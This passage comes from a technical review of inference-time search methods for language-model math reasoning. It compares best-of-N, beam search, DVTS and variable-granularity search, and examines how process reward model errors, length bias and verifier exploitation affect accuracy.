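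Lookahead search is a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search that leaves out the random exploration. Snell and colleagues say that exploration mainly helps a program learn its scoring function, and their PRM was already trained, so they treat lookahead as representative of how such methods would perform at test time. In the 2025 version, they add that a PRM trained together with tree search might do better.

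Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) is meant to keep the surviving candidates from being too closely related. When the Hugging Face team examined the trees that beam search had produced, they saw that all the survivors could descend from a single high-scoring step. DVTS divides the budget among N/M separate trees. With N = 16 and M = 4, there are four trees with four candidate first steps each. Within each tree, the search keeps the best candidate, samples four continuations of it, and repeats until the answer is complete.

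Both methods generate 16 candidate steps per round. If the four best first steps all belong to one tree, beam search keeps all four, while DVTS keeps the best step from each of the four trees. This preserves different approaches to the problem, but DVTS must keep using three quarters of its budget on the other three trees, which may have started badly. With N = 4 and M = 4 there is only one tree, and DVTS is the same as beam search.

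Beam search and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) remain standard methods. Xu (2026), in *Red Hat Research Quarterly*, cites both as examples of existing ways to use more computation at inference.

### The 2024 search experiment

Snell and colleagues tested the methods on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S* as the generator and budgets of up to 256 answers. They compared weighted best-of-N, majority voting, beam search and lookahead search. They ran beam search with M = 4 and M = √N, and lookahead search with k = 3 at both values of M and with k = 1 at M = √N. All the search methods used the same PRM. Lookahead's extra steps count against the budget, so a search with k = 3 and a budget of 256 had only 64 candidates per round.

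At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. The results are charted without a table of values, but judging roughly from the axes, overall accuracy was between about 10% and 40%.

They then sorted the problems into five bins, from easiest to hardest for PaLM 2-S*, and compared beam search (M = 4) with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

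| Difficulty bin | As the budget grows |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search loses accuracy; best-of-N does not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently beats best-of-N |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither method makes much progress |

The two methods had similar overall accuracy at large budgets because beam search was losing accuracy on the easy problems while keeping its advantage on the harder ones. A different mix of problems could have favoured either method. On a set drawn mostly from bins 3 and 4, beam search would have led at every budget tested.

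Snell and colleagues argue that step-by-step guidance can help in the harder bins because the generator seldom produces a correct answer by itself. They attribute the losses on easy problems to verifier exploitation. In bin 5, correct answers are so rare that the search seldom finds one.

They give two reasons for lookahead's poor results. One is that the extra steps use compute, which leaves fewer candidates for the same budget. The other is that lookahead optimises the PRM's score hardest and so exploits its errors most. The 2025 version gives only the first reason. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it compares the methods at equal compute. A test with equal numbers of candidates would show whether lookahead improves the choice of steps at all.

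Each bin holds about 100 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by about one percentage point. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The trends across four budgets are better evidence than the gap between any two bars in the chart. The 2025 version reports broadly similar patterns for two other PaLM 2 models.

The two versions also count budgets differently. The 2024 version did not count the compute used for scoring. In the 2025 version, Snell and colleagues double the budget counted for every method that uses a verifier, so 16 generated answers appear as a budget of 32. This helps majority voting, which uses no verifier, and does not change how beam search and best-of-N compare with each other. Doubling both is fair only if the verifier caches its work between steps, as the previous section showed.

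### The Hugging Face replication

Google had not released PaLM 2-S* as an open model, and Snell and colleagues had published no code. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face repeated their search experiment with open models. The main generator was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and the test set was MATH-500, the same 500 problems. The team ran each method at budgets from 1 to 256 with five random seeds.

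Majority voting improved accuracy up to about 64 answers and then levelled off. Weighted best-of-N did better than plain best-of-N at every budget, especially large ones, but was also levelling off by 256. Beam search with a budget of 4 matched best-of-N with 16, and with 16 it matched best-of-N with 256. With a budget of 32, the small model matched Llama 3.1 8B, which is about eight times its size.

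The 16-fold saving at the larger budget overstates the gain in accuracy, because best-of-N was barely improving by then and even a small lead corresponds to a large difference in budget. The ratios also count only generated answers, not the compute used to score them. *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* (2024), a blog post that repeats part of the experiment, took scoring into account. It found that majority voting sometimes gave slightly better accuracy for the compute than weighted best-of-N, because voting needs no verifier.

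The results by difficulty largely agree with those from PaLM 2-S*. On the two easiest levels, beam search tended to do worse than best-of-N, and sometimes worse than majority voting, especially at large budgets. It gave consistent gains on levels 3 and 4. Hugging Face also found gains on level 5, where Snell and colleagues had found almost none. The levels are relative to each generator, so level 5 contains different problems in the two studies. A problem that is nearly hopeless for one model may be only very hard for the other.

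The overall results differ more. With PaLM 2-S*, beam search's lead over best-of-N disappeared at large budgets, but the Hugging Face team still judged beam search clearly better on the full set. The replication therefore confirms that search helps most on harder problems and can hurt on easy ones, but not that best-of-N catches up overall at some particular budget. The two experiments used different generators and PRMs, and either could explain the discrepancy.

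DVTS partly corrected the weakness on easier problems, beating beam search at large budgets, mainly on easy and medium problems. Beam search remained better at small budgets. This fits how DVTS divides candidates among separate trees. When there are few candidates, each tree has too few to choose from, and when there are many, the separate trees keep the search from committing all of them to one highly scored step. The team got Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to surpass Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model more than 20 times larger, on the same benchmark by using the best method for each difficulty level and budget.

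## Matching the method to the verifier and the generator

Hugging Face ran its searches with a single PRM, as Snell and colleagues did. Changing the verifier can change which method works best for a given generator, because search depends on the verifier more than best-of-N does.

### Why search depends more on the verifier

In best-of-N, a wrong score can only cause a bad choice among finished answers, but in beam search it can also keep the generator from finishing a correct one. Take the earlier example of 16 first steps for the algebra problem, ten correct and six wrong, and suppose the four highest PRM scores go to wrong steps. A beam search that keeps four candidates drops all ten correct starts and can recover only if the generator later corrects the mistake. Best-of-16 finishes all 16 answers, so the PRM's scores for the complete answers can still identify a correct one. In a ten-step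 beam search, this kind of loss can happen at almost every step.

Search also relies on early scores, which are the hardest to get right. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that the correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) reports that reward models built only for complete answers also score partial and complete text inconsistently. A verifier that reranks finished answers well may therefore guide a search badly.

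Some verifier errors do more harm than others. A false positive is a high score for something wrong, and a false negative is a low score for something correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse best-of-N with a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of sampled answers that are correct and α the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then as the number of samples grows,

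accuracy → p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2, accuracy levels off at 38% when α = 0.4 and at 71% when α = 0.1, however many answers the generator writes. A verifier with false negatives but no false positives doesn't impose this ceiling, but it requires more samples.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that training should focus on reducing false positives. That is reasonable, but the harm from false positives and false negatives differs less when a verifier makes both errors. If the verifier with α = 0.4 also rejects half of the correct answers, the 38% ceiling drops to 24%. False negatives also hurt beam search, which has a fixed budget and cannot return to a correct start it has discarded.

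On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69% of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues retrained it on pairs of correct and wrong steps that follow the same text. It then accepted 47% of wrong steps, but rejected 13% of correct ones, up from 4%. Both guided beam search and best-of-N improved with the retrained model. Agrawal and colleagues argue that search benefits more, but their largest reported gains are 22% for search and 33% for best-of-N, so it remains unclear which benefits more.

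### Results by verifier

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the generator and the verifier separately. Their generators were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS on MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024, mostly at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Both search methods used M = 4.

The seven PRMs have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows which method usually did better on MATH-500 when the generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

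| PRM | Models behind its training data | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral 7B, tuned on MetaMath | Best-of-N |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | Mistral 7B, tuned on MetaMath | Best-of-N |
| RLHFlow Deepseek 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Best-of-N |
| Skywork 1.5B and 7B | Llama 2, tuned on mathematics, and Qwen2-Math | Search |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Search |

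With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, searching with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave worse results than a majority vote. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, accuracy kept rising with the budget. The exception was the smaller Skywork PRM, which worked for the Llama model but not for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME24, coverage rose a lot with the budget but accuracy rose only moderately, so even the better PRMs often failed to select the correct answers.

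Liu and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy on MATH:

Y = 7.66 log(X) + 44.31

Here Y is accuracy with test-time compute and X is a PRM's ability to supervise individual steps, as measured in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Doubling X adds 5.3 points of accuracy if the logarithm is natural, or 2.3 points if it is base 10.

The curve is weak evidence for anything beyond a positive correlation. It rests on at most seven PRMs from four teams, and PRMs from the same team share much of their training data and design. The better PRMs also tend to come from stronger base models, so the fit cannot separate the effect of step-level skill from that of general mathematical ability. It covers one benchmark and is no basis for expecting the same slope with a new generator or a better PRM.

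### Results by generator size and difficulty

Among the Qwen2.5 models, search did better than best-of-N with small generators and worse with large ones. Liu and colleagues then divided the problems by pass@1, with easy meaning at least 50%, medium 10% to 50%, and hard below 10%. These are the best methods they found:

| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
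| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The row for small generators matches the 2024 finding that beam search helps on harder problems and can hurt on easy ones. Liu and colleagues explain the last row by saying that a large model reasons well enough not to need step-by-step selection.

The evidence for that row is thin except on the easy problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a pass@1 above 80% on 76.2% of MATH-500, so the medium and hard groups together contain at most the other 119 problems. A test set harder for the 72B model would show more clearly whether best-of-N still wins on medium and hard problems.

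The gain from test-time compute also shrinks as the generator gets stronger. On MATH-500, with the best method for each case, Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 31.6% with a single answer to 76.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 83.8% to 91.8%. A small generator has more room to improve, and it can also benefit from a verifier much larger than itself.

A larger verifier can improve accuracy, but it takes more compute. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 88.0% with the 7B PRM and 91.0% with the 72B PRM. A 72B verifier uses about ten times as much compute to process a token as a 7B generator uses to generate one. Even with caching, switching from the 7B to the 72B PRM therefore multiplies the compute per generated token by about 5.6 (from 14 units to 79). On AIME24, the larger PRM raised accuracy from 33.3% to 36.7%, a difference of one problem.

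Cinquin and colleagues got a less favourable result for search with one of the same verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they paired with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8, using the last step's score, averaged 72.7%. Beam search, which kept four candidates and generated six continuations of each, averaged 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it added up scores. Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither search method differed significantly from best-of-8, although both generated considerably more text.

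These findings may differ from Liu and colleagues' results because the generators differed. Cinquin and colleagues used a model specialised in mathematics, and stronger generators gain less from search. At least one of the model's eight answers was correct on 79.8% of problems, and best-of-8 already selected a correct answer on about 91% of those. The PRM also had not been trained on most of the 23 sets, and its scores were less reliable outside the two benchmarks it had been trained on. A recommendation to search "with a Qwen PRM" therefore needs to specify the generator and the problems too.

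Which method works best can also depend on how the budget is measured. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that, under a fixed time limit, best-of-N did better than Monte Carlo tree search when the limit was short and worse when it was longer. Snell and colleagues, who measured the budget by the number of answers, had found search strongest at small budgets.

### Verifiers trained on another model's answers

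Liu and colleagues attribute the failures with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs largely to distribution shift, a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it has to score. Snell and colleagues had suspected the same cause when best-of-N exploited their first PRM, which was trained on GPT-4's solutions in PRM800K but had to score PaLM 2's. For instance, a PRM might learn that a certain way of setting out a calculation usually accompanies correct steps in GPT-4's solutions. If PaLM 2 writes the same way when it is wrong, the PRM will overrate those answers and best-of-N will select them.

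Snell and colleagues did not isolate this cause. When they replaced PRM800K with rollout labels, they changed both the model that wrote the solutions and the meaning of the labels. Either change could have made the PRM harder to exploit.

A mismatch between model families cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs were trained on solutions by Qwen models yet guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the PRM's base model may matter, because a PRM trained on PRM800K from Qwen2.5-Math-7B generalises better than PRMs built on Mistral and Llama.

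Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the verifier's error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial answer, q₁ the success rate of the model that supplied the rollout labels, and q₂ the success rate of the generator in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The PRM's error in predicting the generator's success has two parts. The first is its error in predicting the success of the model that labelled its training data, and the second comes from using a different generator. Suppose the labelling model would succeed from a step 80% of the time and the generator 30%, and the PRM scores the step at 0.85. Of the 0.55 error, 0.05 comes from the PRM and 0.50 from the change of generator. Better training on the old labels could remove only the 0.05.

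Qiao and colleagues tested this on problems that combine text and images. The PRM's scores overestimated a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model's chance of success on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. This error changes which candidate wins only if it differs between candidates. It does harm when the labelling model can finish an ambitious approach and the generator can't, because the PRM then scores a start that only the stronger model could finish higher than one the generator could.

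To correct for both errors, they combined several scoring heads, giving more weight to reliable heads and to low scores. Average accuracy with best-of-16 was 56.50%, compared with 54.96% for a standard PRM and 54.32% for a majority vote. They did not test beam search.

### Length bias and voting rules

With the same generator and nominal budget, the choice of PRM can greatly change how many tokens a search uses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, searches with the RLHFlow Deepseek PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the RLHFlow Mistral PRM. Both PRMs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the Deepseek PRM's training answers averaged 333.1 tokens, with 58.4 per step, while the Mistral PRM's averaged 236.9, with 46.6 per step. Liu and colleagues suspect that each PRM learned to give higher scores to lengths similar to those in its training data. In one example, the Mistral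 PRM gave high scores to short answers that were wrong.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, without changing the meaning. The PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher. They then trained a correction for length and used it in best-of-16 selection of answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the selected answers were 44% shorter. Subtracting a simple length penalty instead left accuracy at 44.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral generator, the full correction raised accuracy on the same benchmark by only 0.2 points.

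Other verifiers can have the opposite bias, so its direction has to be measured for each one. When GPT-5-mini rated individual steps in *LUCID* (2026), it underrated those of more than 200 characters by about 30 percentage points and shorter ones by 7 to 10. Long steps tended to come later in a solution, where its ratings were already too low, so length does not explain the whole gap.

The choice of voting rule mattered for one PRM and hardly at all for another. Liu and colleagues combined three ways of scoring an answer (the lowest step score, the last, or the average) with plain or weighted selection. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved with each 7B PRM:

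| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-Math PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score, plain / weighted | 87.4 / 87.6 | 83.0 / 86.6 |
| Last step score, plain / weighted | 87.6 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 87.0 |
| Average step score, plain / weighted | 87.8 / 87.6 | 85.8 / 86.8 |
| Majority vote | 87.6 | 86.8 |

Weighted selection scored up to 3.6 points higher than plain selection with the Skywork PRM, but all six rules scored within 0.4 points of each other with the Qwen PRM. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller spread to the Qwen team's use of a language model to remove wrong steps that rollouts had labelled correct, which makes very high scores more trustworthy.

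Neither PRM beat a majority vote by more than 0.2 points at this final stage. But the majority-vote results differ between the columns even though voting ignores the PRM scores, so the two sets of candidates must differ, most likely because each PRM had already guided the search that produced them. If so, the table measures how much a PRM adds after a search and gives little evidence of its value during one.

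### How often to call the verifier

Beam search usually calls the verifier after every line or paragraph, but nothing about the method requires this. Chen and colleagues treat the interval as a setting, g, in a method they call Variable Granularity Search, or VG-Search. With four survivors and four continuations of each, it works as follows:

1. The generator writes 16 candidate steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
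3. The generator extends each of the four by g − 1 further steps, with no scoring.
4. The generator writes four versions of the next step for each, which gives 16 candidates again.
5. The search repeats from the second stage until the answers are complete.

With g = 1 this is ordinary beam search. Larger values save compute mainly because the generator writes only four continuations, instead of 16, between checks. For ten-step answers with 50 tokens per step, Chen and colleagues' cost formula gives these totals:

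| Interval g | Tokens generated | Verifier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32 |

Chen and colleagues say that the method becomes best-of-N when g equals the length of the answer, but by their compute formula it uses less compute than best-of-N. At g = 10, the method generates 2,600 tokens in the example, compared with 8,000 for best-of-16, because it finishes only four of the 16 answers it starts.

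Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of generator and verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 1.5B verifier did best on MATH-500 at g = 3, about four points above its best result at g = 1. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 7B verifier did best at g = 2 and got worse at g = 4. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. They conclude that strong generators need fewer checks. This is plausible and agrees with Liu and colleagues' results across model sizes, but the second pair also has a larger verifier, so generator strength is not the only thing that changed.

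Fewer checks also worked better at larger budgets, while more checks worked better on harder MATH levels. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH, yet all three pairs still tended to do better with fewer checks (g above 1) at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helps more on AIME, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there. If the PRM is the reason, adding checks on the hardest problems would only give unreliable scores more influence.

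The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 1.5B verifier, with g chosen separately for each difficulty level and budget. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Answers | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search, g chosen on other problems | VG-Search, g chosen on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
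| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

With 64 answers, the paper's method beats beam search by 3.1 points, and this gain holds when g is chosen on other problems. With 256 answers, it beats best-of-N by 3.6 points and uses over 52% fewer operations, but g was chosen on the test problems themselves. When g is chosen on other problems, that gain falls to 3.2 points and the saving to 41%. DVTS comes much closer to the method than beam search or best-of-N does, within 0.4 to 0.9 points, or two to five problems out of 500. The saving in compute is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

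Chen and colleagues also asked where to use the operations saved. Calling a 7B verifier every second step gave higher accuracy than calling a 1.5B verifier at every step when the compute budget was large, but lower accuracy when it was small. Generating more continuations at each check raised accuracy only a little.

### A theory of the best frequency

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) try to derive how often to check from the budget, the problem's difficulty and the verifier's accuracy. In their model, GRACE, g runs from 0 (one check of the finished answer) to 1 (a check after every step). This is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' g, where a higher value means fewer checks.

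The model is based on the assumptions that more frequent checks always make the verifier more accurate, that verification compute grows linearly with g, and that the probability of success is log-concave in g and so has a single peak. Under these assumptions, more checks improve selection but leave compute for fewer answers, and the best g balances the two effects. Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that frequent checks work better when the compute budget is large or the problem is hard.

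The first assumption is doubtful for a real PRM. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, PRM scores were less reliable for early steps. Chen and colleagues' strongest generator did worse with a check at every step than with a check at every third step.

The mathematics also has errors that affect the conclusion:

- The formula for success is 1 − (1 − δ)^N × (1 − P), where δ is the chance that one answer is correct, N is the number of answers and P is the chance that the verifier picks out a correct one. The result can never be lower than coverage. With δ = 0.1, N = 16 and P = 0.5, coverage is 81% and the formula gives 91%, although selection can't succeed on problems with no correct answer.
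- Krasniqi and colleagues call δ "difficulty", but a higher δ means an easier problem. Their threshold budget, above which frequent checks win, falls as δ rises. Hard problems therefore need a larger budget before frequent checks pay, which is the opposite of what they conclude.
- The threshold has the units of one divided by a cost, so comparing it with a budget gives different answers depending on whether costs are in tokens or thousands of tokens.

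The experiments support the claim about difficulty better than the claim about budgets. On MATH-500, Krasniqi and colleagues compared best-of-N using an ORM with beam search using a PRM:

| Method | Easy, N = 4 | Easy, N = 32 | Hard, N = 4 | Hard, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 88.3 | 89.7 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| Beam search with a PRM | 85.7 | 87.4 | 43.8 | 63.1 |

They write that the PRM wins at both difficulty levels when the budget is large, but on easy problems the ORM still leads by 2.3 points, down from 2.6 at the small budget. The ORM and the PRM are also different models with different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking more often. Their adaptive algorithm is a form of reranking, because it only scores finished answers and never steers the generator.

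The algorithm beat the best fixed method by 2.4 points on MATH-500 and by 3.4 on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30. Chen and colleagues found that fewer checks worked better at larger budgets, which contradicts the prediction about budgets. Their measurements are safer to rely on than the prediction.

### The test to run first

A published ranking of PRMs cannot show how well a verifier judges a particular generator. Testing the pair directly takes a few hundred problems with known answers, similar to those the system will face:

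1. Sample 16 answers to each problem with the generator and settings that will be used later, and group the problems by pass@1.
2. Score the finished answers. Within each problem, take pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and count how often the correct one scores higher. A verifier that guesses gets 50%.
3. Compare best-of-16 with a majority vote in each difficulty group.
4. Cut some answers off early, halfway and late. Sample 16 rollouts from each cut with the same generator, as Qiao and colleagues did, and compare the success rates with the PRM's scores.
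5. Among cuts with similar success rates, check whether longer steps get higher or lower scores.

The fourth step needs the most compute. With 200 problems, four answers to each and three cuts per answer, it takes 38,400 rollouts. If these average half an answer in length, they use as much compute as solving 1,200 problems with a budget of 16.

The fourth step should compare only partial solutions to the same problem at the same depth, because those are the candidates beam search ranks against each other. A PRM can do well across a whole dataset just by recognising which problems are easy, but that doesn't help it choose a step. High scores for partial solutions from which the generator rarely succeeds deserve the most attention, because a search would follow these false positives.

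If the verifier ranks finished answers well but ranks solutions cut off early poorly, best-of-N or a search with few checks is the better choice. If it ranks solutions cut off early well on medium and hard problems, beam search is worth trying on those problems, even if best-of-N is still used for easy ones. If best-of-16 doesn't beat a majority vote, reranking with the verifier isn't worth the compute. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues give a score above which search is worthwhile, so when the result is close, it makes sense to run both methods on the same problems at equal compute.

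## Recognising and limiting search that exploits the verifier

A verifier that passes these checks still makes mistakes, and a larger budget gives a search more chances to find them. Verifier exploitation occurs when selection or search raises the verifier's score without raising the chance of a correct answer. It can lower conversion, when a wrong answer gets the highest score, or coverage, when the search discards every partial answer that the generator could still have finished correctly. A method that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the other.

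### When a wrong answer scores highest

Agrawal and colleagues' ceiling for a verifier that only accepts or rejects also applies when the generator keeps writing answers until the verifier accepts one, as a programmer might do with a set of unit tests. Let p again be the share of answers that are correct, f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer (their α), and t the chance that it accepts a correct one, which their formula sets to 1. On each try, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability pt and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

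pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of tries does not appear in the formula, so a larger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes but does not make the passing answer more likely to be correct. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the accepted answer is correct 93% of the time in an easier case (p = 0.6) and 50% of the time in a harder one (p = 0.1). An acceptance takes 1.7 tries on average in the easier case and 5.6 in the harder one. In the harder case, a stricter verifier with f = 0.01 raises the 50% to 91%, while raising t to 1 instead raises it only to 53%.

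*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The paper used the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B wrongly converted every number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

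Weaker models produced these false positives more often. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget. The formula predicts part of this, because a lower p lowers the ceiling even when f stays the same. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

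The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of tries. This looks odd, because each try is independent of the last. It happens because easy tasks get an accepted program early, so the tasks still being tried are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ with a simple model in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), t = 1 and f = 0.25. These values give the following results, as percentages of all tasks:

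| Try | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Share of this try's acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58 |

With unlimited tries, 72% of tasks end with a correct program and 28% with a wrong one, which is still better than the 56% accuracy of a single unchecked answer. But if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third try loses more than it gains, so it is better to stop after two failed tries and submit nothing.

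In the measured results, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama models tested. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. The result is less general when the penalty is low. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives rose slowly and many more tries were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

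Best-of-N ranks answers instead of accepting the first good one, so the number of samples does affect the result. Suppose correct answers never score above 0.95, but 1% of wrong answers have some feature that earns them 0.99. On a problem with p = 0.6, the chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1.6% with four samples, 6% with 16 and 64% with 256. Plain best-of-256 would then usually submit a wrong answer, even though most of the samples are correct. Weighted selection resists this, because about 150 correct answers easily outweigh one or two overrated ones.

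Weighting protects beam search less, because many of its final candidates may share one overrated step.

### Padding and very short solutions

In the 2024 search experiment, Snell and colleagues found that search produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little information and others that were only one or two steps long. In one of their published examples, the task is to convert 42 baps into daps, both made-up units, given that four daps are worth seven yaps and five yaps are worth three baps. The table shows a shortened version of the solution, with the PRM's score after each step.

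| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 dap is 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| 1 yap is 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| These values will give the answer | 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
| More closing remarks and a restatement of the answer | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Blank steps at the end | 0.64 |

The answer is correct, and the scores up to that point rise as less work remains, as they should. The PRM estimates the chance that a solution will end correctly. A closing remark after the answer hardly changes that chance, so it scores about as high as the answer itself. Beam search compares partial solutions by this estimate alone, so it ranks a finished solution that adds "And we're done!" at 0.91 above an unfinished one at 0.60, although only the unfinished one could still add something new.

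Padding wastes compute and displaces other solutions. It can also distort the final vote. If the last step's score counts as the whole answer's score, this correct answer gets a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.92. But the example does not show a wrong answer winning, so it cannot by itself explain why beam search lost accuracy on easy problems.

Snell and colleagues suggest that those losses occur because the verifier already judges most easy problems correctly, so stronger optimisation mainly amplifies irrelevant features that it has learned to reward. Brevity could be such a feature if short solutions in the training data were usually correct.

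The padding is easy to prevent. The search can end a solution at its final answer and reject blank or repeated steps. Yu and colleagues prioritised non-duplicate steps in their experiments, but their search still fell behind repeated sampling, so removing repetition is not enough.

### When the search discards every valid path

A path is a partial answer and the steps that led to it. It is valid if the generator can still finish it correctly. Suppose a search makes 20 selections, and each has a 97% chance of keeping at least one valid path if there is one to keep. The chance that a valid path survives all 20 is 0.97^20, or 54%. To raise that to 90%, each selection would need a 99.5% chance of keeping one.

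The calculation treats the selections as independent. Real errors may be less harmful if paths that survive the early steps are easy to recognise later, or more harmful if the verifier scores an unusual but correct method low at every step.

Yu and colleagues measured this loss in February 2025. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and tested them on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on MATH. They used two types of verifier, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data and an outcome value model, which is trained only on whether complete answers are right but also scores partial answers. They compared the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, averaging over three runs.

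On GSM8K, search with the PRM led by more than 20 points at a sample size of 1, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the outcome value model fell behind at a sample size of 4. At 32, it trailed by about 20 points, and search with the PRM trailed by almost 30. Search fell behind even though it generated more text at each sample size.

The table shows the coverage of search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on each difficulty level of MATH:

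| MATH level | PRM, sample size 1 | PRM, sample size 32 | Outcome value model, sample size 1 | Outcome value model, sample size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

At the larger sample size, the loss is greater at level 5 than at level 1 with both verifiers, though with the PRM it peaks at level 4. When Yu and colleagues left level 5 out of the training data, the loss on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points with the outcome value model, and from 37.8 to 39.1 with the PRM.

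The PRM's larger losses are weak evidence about PRMs in general. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data and suspect that this hurt their PRM. Liu and colleagues also found that search did worse than best-of-N with a PRM trained on that data.

Yu and colleagues examined where searches failed when using the outcome value model with 64 candidates and eight survivors per step. They sampled four rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any of its rollouts was correct. They attributed a failure to the generator if some step had no valid candidate, and to selection if valid candidates existed but the verifier kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures.

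These shares probably overstate the verifier's part on MATH, because this test of validity has the same weakness as a hard label. With 16 rollouts, a path from which the generator succeeds only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of counting as valid. Dropping it then counts as a selection failure, although the generator would probably not have finished it correctly.

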